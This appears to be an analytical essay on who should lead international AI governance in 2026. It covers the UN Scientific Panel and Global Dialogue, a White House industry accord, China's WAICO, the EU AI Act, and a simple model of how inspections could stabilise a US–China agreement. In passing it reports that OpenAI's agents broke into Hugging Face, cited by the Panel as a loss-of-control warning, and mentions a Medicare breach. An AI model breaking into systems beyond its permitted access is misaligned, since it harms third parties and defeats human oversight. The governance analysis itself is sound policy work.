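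Industry leaders also disagree about whether to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want development to continue at full speed, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026). If only some developers slow down, the only effect may be to change which company is ahead. A company with a two-month lead over its closest rival would end up a month behind if it paused alone for three months, so it has reason to pause only if the rival does too or if its lead is longer than the pause.

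Companies could agree to pause together, but competition law makes this risky, since rivals who jointly hold back a product may be acting as an illegal cartel. A government could remove this risk by ordering the pause or exempting the agreement. A company that would like to slow down may also need someone else to make its rivals slow down, which is a decent reason to believe that the companies' requests for regulation are at least partly sincere.

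### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Brussels Times reported that it focuses mainly on self-regulation. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump will name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could ignore it without breaking any law specific to AI. At most, the US Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

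The commitment to an external auditor is the most substantial of these, but the companies would largely control the details that determine its value. Financial audits are useful because the law sets accounting standards and punishes false accounts. AI auditors have no comparable agreed standard, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures even if those procedures were poor.

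Huang and Zuckerberg signed the accord although they opposed slowing down, which suggests that its terms would do little to slow anyone. Of the six companies that signed it, only Anthropic and OpenAI were among the first ten to sign the Paris appeal. Google and Meta had accepted an American president's voluntary terms but not the French ones, while Microsoft and Mistral AI had done the reverse. No Chinese developer is on either list.

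A company can bind itself without waiting for its rivals, and outsiders could then check whether it had. Amodei's offer of access is the best example, because Anthropic committed to it on its own and Altman promised to match it. But the September dispute with AISI shows how such an offer could end, since an evaluator who works inside a company still depends on that company's government.

Companies have the staff for the technical work, more so than most governments, but understanding a technology is different from overseeing it, as OpenAI's delay in documenting the Medicare breach suggests. Their staff would also have to judge whether a delay is necessary when it would cost the company money. Tallberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies have adopted ethical guidelines while avoiding regulation, which critics call "ethics washing".

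Acceptance by others is the companies' weakest point. Customers can leave a company and shareholders can replace its directors, but a person whose bank or hospital is attacked by the company's AI agent may be neither a customer nor a shareholder. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to a few companies and individuals, and that institutions created after the Second World War were not equipped for this. Altman said at Évian that safety should not be left to technology companies, which suggests that even one of the industry's best-known leaders would not claim the role for them.

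## The United Nations as leader

In Barbados, Guterres said the United Nations was among the institutions not equipped for the shift of power to AI companies. According to UN News, he also insisted that it had the legitimacy to lead as the only body where the whole world is represented. These statements are compatible, since an organisation can have the best claim to lead and still lack the means.

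### A seat for every state

The first argument for the UN as leader is its membership. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, however few chips or engineers it has, and each can attend the Global Dialogue. In ITU's press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the organisers stressed that developing countries take part as full participants, not observers.

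Many of these states have no seat in any other AI forum. The Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside all seven of the initiatives it examined. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus in 2024. He probably meant forums with limited membership.

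*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, reports 163 country delegations at the dialogue, so at least 30 UN members sent nobody despite having a seat.

The last part of the argument is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. AI can harm a country that has no developers and whose laws the developers can easily ignore, as Mottley's example of the hacked bank suggests. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, argues in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that countries without major laboratories are already building AI into public services and infrastructure but have no influence over how companies design or release the systems.

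This is a good argument for giving every state a voice, but a weaker one for letting the UN lead, because a universal forum could comment on rules that a smaller group writes. The UN also represents governments rather than people. Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with about 1.4 billion, and a government that jails its critics votes on their behalf. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, therefore wants citizens' assemblies on AI and a UN parliamentary assembly. In Tallberg and colleagues' terms, the UN gives good access to states but much less to their people.

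### The case for a smaller role

After a draft of the Advisory Body's final report leaked, Kerry (2024) set out the main objections in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*. Kerry, a Brookings scholar, later joined Meltzer and others in defending overlapping networks. He agreed that AI needs international cooperation, but thought the draft wrongly assumed that this requires comprehensive global governance.

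He was not troubled by the count of 118. He argued that G7 members lead because AI is most advanced in their countries, so they have the most urgent need to act and the resources to do it. He also thought the count left out indirect participation, and named 19 countries of the Global South that had joined the OECD's work, GPAI, the Hiroshima supporters' group or the Bletchley Declaration. But the Global South has more than a hundred countries, and only three of the 19 are African.

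Kerry's argument that smaller groups are faster has held up only partly. He gave four examples of their work leading to action: the EU's legislation, a Canadian bill, President Biden's executive order, and the scientific report that Britain had commissioned. The EU's law and the scientific report have survived. The Canadian bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and a UN resolution would not have saved it. President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. Small groups move quickly, but their results can disappear when a member's government changes.

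His point about knowledge is stronger. The IPCC has a vast record of weather and climate observations, whereas a fairly small group of experts has most of the data on AI. Most of the 193 governments would vote on technical rules without access to the evidence for them.

He also warned that moving more of the work to the UN would sharpen geopolitical divisions. A vote in November 2026 supports him. Vedomosti's *UN General Assembly Adopts AI Resolution Proposed by Russia* (2026, in Russian) reports that the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian text on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text opposes a monopoly on AI by a handful of companies and states and calls for wider access for developing countries. A Chinese resolution with similar aims had the support of 140 countries in July 2024. Russia's deputy ambassador blamed Western states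 for the opposition. Given the war in Ukraine, Russia's sponsorship probably mattered at least as much as the content.

Kerry wanted the UN to concentrate on access to AI and on capacity building, where he thought its broad membership was a decisive advantage. A UN office for AI could help UN bodies work together but should not make policy. Under this division of labour, the UN would spread the benefits of AI and smaller groups would manage the risks. Its weakness is that countries outside the smaller groups also face the risks.

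Technology companies have a separate objection. The trade association CCIA (2026), in its submission to the Dialogue, asked that companies take part "on equal footing with governments" and that the Dialogue complement existing work. Companies have much of the knowledge that governments lack. But equal footing would undercut the best argument for a UN lead, because it would give the most powerful firms, which already have influence elsewhere, the same standing as states that have a voice only at the UN.

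### Seven recommendations, two new bodies

The Advisory Body published its final report in September 2024, three days before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact. Its members described the report as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. They decided against recommending an international AI agency, but thought states might need one with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious. They made seven recommendations, which have had very different results.

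| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel | created, with 40 members |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | created, but it meets once a year |
| An exchange for AI standards | a shared database, with no role in judging the standards |
| A network for capacity building | running, with 27 centres in five regions |
| A global fund for AI | proposed, with no donors named |
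| A global framework for AI data | not adopted; a UN working group studies data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | an office for all digital technology, opened in 2025 |

The result is closer to what Kerry wanted than to the draft he criticised. He had objected to a forum that would "set the framework for global cooperation" and an exchange that would evaluate standards, and governments approved neither in that form. They have also been slow to pay for the part he supported. Berliner Zeitung reports a target of about three billion dollars for the fund's initial pledges.

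### What resolution 79/325 allows

In the Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue without saying how either would work. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms. The General Assembly adopted these without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, the four-page *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

The Scientific Panel has 40 members with three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends all of them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. All members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes an annual summary report and shorter briefs on particular subjects, and can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

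The resolution limits the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research, in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It gives the Panel no right to test models or to demand data from a company or government. If a laboratory keeps a worrying result secret, the Panel will probably never see it. The nationality rule limits the United States and China to four members between them, a tenth of the Panel, although the Panel estimates that they have 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

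The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. The resolution does not provide for the Dialogue to negotiate rules or to check whether anyone follows them. The closest the process comes to negotiation is a set of talks between the second pair of co-chairs and governments on priorities, which are meant to produce "common understandings".

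The resolution also limits both bodies in other ways:

- They deal only with non-military AI, so they cannot discuss autonomous weapons.
- The UN must support them "within existing resources", with any extra money coming from voluntary donations that it makes public.
- The Assembly may decide in September 2027 whether and how to continue their terms of reference, when the Panel's members will have served only about half of their three years.

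Together these terms give the UN a way to collect evidence and bring governments together, but no way to act on what either produces.

### Who controls the scientists

The Panel's independence was one of the main disputes in the negotiations. According to Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the Panel, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such influence (Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). After the adoption, the EU's speaker praised the Panel's scientific independence, while the developing countries' speaker said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their priorities (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable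 Representation*).

Both sides had a reasonable case. In the IPCC and the equivalent body for biodiversity, governments help to choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries line by line or in similar detail. A government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dismiss later. But approval is slow, and governments can use it to weaken findings. According to Oweke, the IPCC's assessments take six to seven years, and approving them has become harder as climate policy has become more politicised. The AI Panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. A panel that needed line-by-line approval from 193 governments could not have reported that quickly, but no government has committed itself to the AI Panel's findings.

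The members can also respond to events between reports. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the Panel called the case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control over AI.

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from companies and from the UN itself. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 seats, yet four of the members chosen work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay free of the companies' influence. But excluding these members would have deprived the Panel of some of the few experts with inside knowledge of unpublished research.

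The UN's agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, so governments limited them to administrative support. Oweke adds that governments were unwilling to put the UN's digital technology office in charge of that support. Yet Guterres announced at the Panel's first meeting that his technology envoy, who leads that office, would coordinate the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Members still serve in a personal capacity, so this arrangement gives the UN more influence over the Panel's logistics than over its conclusions.

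### What governments put first

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Dialogue. According to the ITU's press release, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The submissions came only from those who chose to write, so they do not measure public opinion.

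The ranking still matters because only governments negotiate the common understandings and vote on whether the process continues. Civil society and companies can write to the Dialogue and speak there, but if their priorities differ from those of governments, the governments' will normally prevail. In the resolution, governments had already defined the Dialogue's purpose as helping AI to serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides, with safe systems as one of the seven subjects.

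Guterres opened the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July with four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs' summary, as excerpted in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, identifies four areas of emerging convergence: weighing AI's promise against its risks, closing the divides in infrastructure and skills, protecting human rights and especially children, and cooperating because nobody can govern AI alone. Neither safety nor red lines, his first two priorities, is a separate area. The summary calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform", a much smaller role than leader.

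Someone who fears catastrophic misuse or loss of control could reasonably conclude that a UN-led process would spend most of its effort on other things. Kerry had predicted this when he observed that many member states care more about the benefits of AI than about safety. But governments that put capacity first do not necessarily oppose safety. Many of them cannot test a model in their own languages or staff an office that could receive a warning like the one OpenAI sent to Australia, so some capacity building is also safety work. The Panel made this connection the day before the Barbados summit, in a brief recommending that countries test systems in local languages to find out where they are unsafe.

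Governments also sent their submissions before the autumn, and before the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In a new round of submissions, governments might rank safety higher, particularly governments that signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

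### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, with more than 250 participants. UN News reported that at the closing press conference Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on his framework for managing AI risks, which would be easy. Finishing the framework "within the next year", as Arab News quoted him in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, would be much harder, since governments needed eleven months to agree on four pages about a panel and an annual meeting.

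The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. In his opening remarks, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, and rejected a one-size-fits-all model (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). This sounds more like a way of connecting national systems than the IAEA-style agency he welcomed in 2023.

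The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, a political appeal with no firm funding. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the call urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, and that participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors for countries to share. Although the meeting was about safety, its most concrete proposals concerned capacity.

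Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

### The calendar to late 2027

| Date | Event | Result or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Scientific Panel's preliminary report | warned that safeguards lag behind capabilities |
| 6–7 July 2026 | first Global Dialogue, Geneva | co-chairs' summary, published in September |
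| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown summit | call for a framework within a year |
| 15 December 2026 | informal General Assembly meeting on responsible AI | to build support for the second Dialogue |
| 3–4 May 2027 | second Global Dialogue, New York | another co-chairs' summary |
| September 2027 | review of the Global Digital Compact | may decide the future of both bodies |
| November 2027 | Guterres's deadline | a framework, if states agree to one |

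The December meeting is informal, so delegates will not adopt a resolution there. The governments' talks on common understandings are probably the better place to start work on a framework, because they already have a mandate and feed into the September review. Starting there would leave only about two months between the review and the deadline.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a roadmap with six outcomes, including a framework for evaluating frontier models and a paper on options for making the institutions more coherent. The Geneva summary supplied none of them, but the researchers had expected the work to take two Dialogues, so the New York Dialogue will be a fairer test of the roadmap.

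In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a different route, a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which is close to the treaty that Villalobos and Maas had recommended. Biometric Update reports that he pointed to the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, so these bodies could serve as models for the work under one treaty. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had asked the General Assembly to start negotiations. It remains open whether countries would recognise each other's model tests and whether any international body could enforce the convention.

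### The four tests applied

The UN does worst at bringing in those who build frontier AI. The United States and China both let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, and scientists from both countries sit on the Panel. But the Panel cannot prescribe anything, so a government loses nothing by tolerating it. Neither country signed the Call for Control, and nothing in Bridgetown indicated that either had accepted Guterres's framework.

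The UN is more widely accepted than any company or summit host. Nearly every government accepts its right to bring states together, and Kerry, one of its sharper critics, wants it to lead on development. But acceptance of the UN as a place to talk doesn't extend to letting it make safety rules. The Russian resolution shows that governments can split even over access to AI.

Staffing is a serious weakness. The Dialogue's secretariat combines people from the ITU, UNESCO, the digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office, all of whom have other work. None of these bodies comes close to AISI's ability to test unreleased models. But the UN can do technical work with wide participation when an agency has a narrow mandate and permanent staff. For example, the ITU group that writes security standards has increased its projects on AI agents from 8 to 25 in a year, according to Biometric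 Update, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at its June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank.

Willingness to bind oneself is a hard criterion to apply to the UN, which does not build frontier models. It has no product to protect, so it is a more credible neutral host than the companies. But the limits would apply to its members and their companies, and states would have to accept them by treaty or the Security Council would have to impose them. The United States and China can each veto a Council decision, and neither has to sign a treaty.

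## The United States, China and groups of allied states as leaders

The United States and China can each block a Security Council decision on AI with a veto, and both also have plans of their own. Groups of allied states have written most of the detailed rules so far. The same four tests apply to each candidate for leadership: whether it can bring in the developers of frontier AI, whether others accept it as a leader, whether it can staff the work, and whether it will accept binding rules itself.

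The United States should pass the first test easily. Most leading developers are American companies under American law, and the Scientific Panel estimated that the country has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It has difficulty with the other three tests, mostly because of its policies.

### What Washington rejects

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A month earlier the United States had let the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. The two positions are compatible because neither body has authority over AI. Kratsios's objection to international authority leaves room for talks, technical work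 between institutes and coalitions that the United States chooses.

He applied the same rule to China a year later. After the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, he wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which is awkward for Andy Burnham's plans for the G20 in 2027.

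President Trump repeated the position in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" what he calls super intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

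The United States does want to lead, though in a different way. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, told officials to export American chips, models and standards to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. This is structural leadership in Young's sense. It needs no treaty or secretariat, because a country that runs its public services on American systems has to accept its American suppliers' terms.

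### An order felt abroad

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for everyone, including users abroad, for 18 days. OpenAI's founders had wanted an international authority that could restrict deployment, and the US government briefly restricted it through its power over one company. No other government could do the same to most of the leading developers, which is the best argument for American leadership. If Congress passed strict rules for frontier models, they would cover most of these developers before any treaty talks had begun.

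The same episode shows why others might not accept that leadership. Customers in other countries lost access to the models because of a decision their governments had no part in. In September the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, then relented in October. Both restrictions lasted only weeks, but a hospital or ministry abroad could not have known that when it lost access. An ally that cannot predict such decisions has reason to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

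American power also has limits, since an order to a company cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded and does not apply to Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), carrying a Reuters report).

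The United States does less well on the third and fourth tests. American companies have plenty of expert staff, but the government's own testing centre has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The accord that six companies signed at the White House is voluntary, and in Geneva the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Because the US government controls so much of frontier AI and accepts so few limits on it, other states have little reason to accept limits themselves.

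### From an initiative to an organisation

China first set out its approach in a text, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It turned to an institution in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a thirteen-point action plan. Guey and colleagues list the plan's principles as benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

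Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO will be an "independent intergovernmental" organisation based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is therefore not a UN agency, although China asked in 2023 for talks within the UN framework. The agreement does commit WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the ceremony. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

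These terms describe what the organisation is for. The published accounts of the signing do not mention how members will vote, who will pay, or how many must ratify before the agreement takes effect. All three matter for judging whether WAICO would let others lead alongside China:

- **Voting.** In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016, it holds about a quarter of the votes, and major decisions need three-quarters. China can therefore block them alone. One vote per country would give it the same formal weight as Laos.
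- **Funding.** If China pays for most of the staff and computing power, it will have a good deal of influence over who receives them, whatever the voting rule.
- **Entry into force.** A signature normally shows that a government intends to join. A treaty takes effect once enough signatories have ratified it, and the Kyoto Protocol showed how long that can take.

WAICO should score 2 on the formalisation scale that Guey and colleagues use, because its founding agreement provides a charter and a defined membership. Any one of a permanent staff, a budget or voting rules would raise its score to 3, the same as the UN's panel and dialogue.

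### The 29 founders

It is unclear from the reports whether China is one of the 29 founding members. According to Xinhua's headline, 29 countries signed. If that is literally true, they include China, because Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for it. But the article mentions his signature separately from those of the representatives of "the 29 countries". Gokce (2026), relaying Xinhua's report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, wrote that Wang "and" those representatives signed, which suggests 30 signatories.

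*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, lists the founders as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28. China is probably the 29th founder, though the list may be incomplete, or the 12 Asian countries may already include China.

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues made three predictions. One was that members would be mainly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. On the count above, with China as the last founder, 26 of the 29 members come from Africa, Asia or Latin America, and none belongs to the G7. The prediction holds, although it was an easy one. Brazil and Indonesia belong to the G20, which has its own AI principles, so not every founder was outside existing groups that address AI.

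They also predicted that the founding terms would set no political condition for entry. The reported agreement sets none, and founders as different as Brazil and Cuba could hardly have met the same one. But if existing members must approve each new member, they can still refuse an applicant without giving a reason. The accession rule will therefore be a better guide than the list of founders to how selective the organisation is.

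The last prediction was that few members would also belong to GPAI, the partnership that began among advanced democracies. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, so some governments evidently see no need to choose. GPAI now has 44 member governments, equal to about 23% of UN membership, so 29 countries picked at random would include six or seven of them. The prediction holds if Brazil and Serbia are the only two founders in GPAI, since that is well below chance, but fails if four or five of the African and Asian founders are also members.

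All three predictions could come true whether WAICO turned out to be an open organisation or a circle of China's partners. It would be better evidence of openness if a wealthy democracy joined, or if a critic of Beijing applied and was admitted.

### Rival, complement or caucus

Guey and colleagues consider whether WAICO is a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a coordinating group for the Global South, which they call "a caucus with an address". They think the last fits the evidence best.

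WAICO would count as a rival to an existing body only if its rules or practices conflicted with that body's, and no one has reported any such rules yet. For now it competes for members and attention. That competition can still change the older bodies, as the International Renewable Energy Agency seems to have changed the International Energy Agency. The OECD and GPAI might offer developing countries more if those countries had an alternative.

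WAICO could also plausibly complement the UN's work. The UN's proposed global fund for AI has no named donors, and China could pay through WAICO for some of the training and computing power the fund was supposed to provide. Poorer countries would benefit, but they would also have less reason to press rich governments to pay into the UN's fund, and some might regard the UN's bodies as dispensable when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

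The paper does not discuss one problem with reading WAICO as a caucus. Developing countries already have a caucus at the UN, the bloc of 134 that negotiated over the Scientific Panel's independence, and it has more than four times as many members as WAICO. WAICO could add access to Chinese models and a permanent staff who work on AI. It would also give a formal place in the group to China, which works alongside the bloc, and Russia, which is outside it. A common text from WAICO's founders at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 would be the first real evidence for this reading.

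China is well accepted as a leader in some regions, and 140 countries supported its AI resolution in 2024. But China is poorly placed to bring in developers, because it can call on its own companies but has no power over American ones, and nothing in WAICO's reported terms would attract them.

China's record of accepting limits on its own AI is mixed. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments for public chatbots and similar services that can influence opinion, so it limits its own companies more than the United States does. It has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), although in 2023 it objected to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. But the reported terms of the WAICO agreement don't require any member, including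 China, to limit its most advanced models.

### What became of the Hiroshima code

When the G7 leaders welcomed their code for AI developers in October 2023, they promised only to work out how to monitor it. The OECD took on that job and launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Developers can choose to fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models, and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

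This improves on a code that nobody followed up, because outsiders can compare the answers and a company that publishes a false one risks trouble under consumer or securities law. But the companies describe their own conduct, no inspector checks what they write, and a developer that doesn't take part loses nothing. The G7 passes the staffing test only because the OECD does the work, and it barely passes the fourth test because the code sets expectations for companies and almost none for the seven governments.

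### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Nine countries and the European Union signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Unlike the Hiroshima code, the convention would be legally binding, but it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. It had not met that condition a year after opening for signature.

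The convention requires governments to make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights and that people can challenge decisions that affect them. Each party can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take other measures of its own. Parties may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. Private companies build the most capable models, and defence ministries are very interested in them, so a state could ratify the convention in good faith and change little about how anyone builds those models.

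### European law outside Europe

The EU's AI Act is the one allied instrument with real force. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the Act wherever it is based, and some of the Act's duties also apply to companies outside the EU if their systems' output is used there. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

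The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules beyond Europe. A company may follow those rules everywhere if the European market is too large to give up and one product is cheaper to build than two. European data protection law spread partly in this way, and many countries then copied it. Most of the large American developers signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

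The Brussels effect is weaker for AI than for many products. A company can run the same model with different settings in different regions, or keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The EU has little leverage over Chinese developers who serve mainly Chinese users.

Of all the candidates, the EU does best at binding itself, since its law covers European and foreign companies on the same terms. This is easier for the EU because few frontier developers are European, the main one being France's Mistral AI, so a strict rule burdens it less than it would the United States. Critics in Washington make this point, though the rule may still be a good one.

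### Cohesion and exclusion

Guey and colleagues distinguish between AI institutions meant to build a community of like-minded states, which accept a small membership for the sake of agreement, and those meant to include as many states as possible, which accept vaguer norms. The table compares the main allied arrangements with WAICO.

| Arrangement | States | What it demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
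| Hiroshima code | the G7, with 49 supporters by early 2025 | answers to a questionnaire, from developers that volunteer | nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | nine countries and the EU on the first day, more since | laws that protect human rights, with exemptions | the parties, from one another's reports |
| EU AI Act | 27 | binding duties for companies, with fines | the Commission and national authorities |
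| WAICO | 29 founders | no duties reported so far | no checks reported so far |

Shared values have not been enough to produce strict rules, since neither the Hiroshima code nor the Council of Europe's convention is strict. The EU does have strict rules, but it also has a parliament, a court and the power to fine, which its members built up over decades for other reasons. A group of allies would find that hard to copy by agreeing on principles.

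The allies are less cohesive than they were in 2023. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 it was telling its companies to withhold models from its closest partner. A group of allies built around American technology would have a leading member that disagrees with most of the others about regulation. A group without the United States would be more united, but it would contain hardly any of the companies it wanted to regulate.

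Excluding countries also has drawbacks. China and most of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found in none of the seven initiatives it examined had no part in the Hiroshima code, and WAICO's founders include countries that might have joined a broader group if one had existed. Allied groups needn't include every country in all their work. They are well suited to work that involves secrets, such as the joint American and British tests of unreleased models, but leading other countries is a broader job.

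### If rivalry is the real obstacle

Some people think the debate over institutions misses the point because rules for frontier AI need both the United States and China. In their view, each country fears falling behind the other more than it fears the technology, and no institutional design can change that. If they are right, the choice between one body and several is premature until the two countries agree to negotiate. Roberts and colleagues used a milder form of this argument against a central body.

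The first step is sound for frontier models, but not for every problem that AI causes. The EU, for example, can regulate hiring software on its own. The second step fits many official statements. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he also dislikes regulation in general, so rivalry may be only part of his reason, and American policy might not change much without competition from China.

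The last step, that no institution can help, is the weakest. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each country values the outcomes as follows:

- both hold back: 3
- both race: 2
- it races while the other holds back: 4
- it holds back while the other races: 0

Without any checks, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Now suppose that inspections have a chance *d* of catching a country that races in secret, and that the other country then starts racing too. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*, on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Keeping it is therefore better whenever *d* is more than one half, even though neither country's preferences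 have changed.

The result depends on what happens after a country is caught cheating. If its secret project gives it a permanent lead, being caught might still be worth 3.5. Cheating is then worth 4 − 0.5*d*, which is never less than 3.5, so even perfect inspection fails and the pessimists are right.

So the main question is whether someone can detect cheating early enough for the other side to catch up. As with an IAEA for AI, early detection looks possible for very large training runs but much harder for better training methods or copied model weights. Smuggling makes even chips harder to count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled, according to A News.

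History is also against the strongest form of the argument, that rivals cannot cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they helped found the IAEA in 1957, set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, and signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents between their navies at sea. None of these ended the rivalry. They covered things both sides wanted to avoid, and it is easier for rivals to agree on such things than to give up an advantage.

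### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China started with an agreement to talk about AI, which is the easier kind to reach. Their officials met once on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no regular series followed. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

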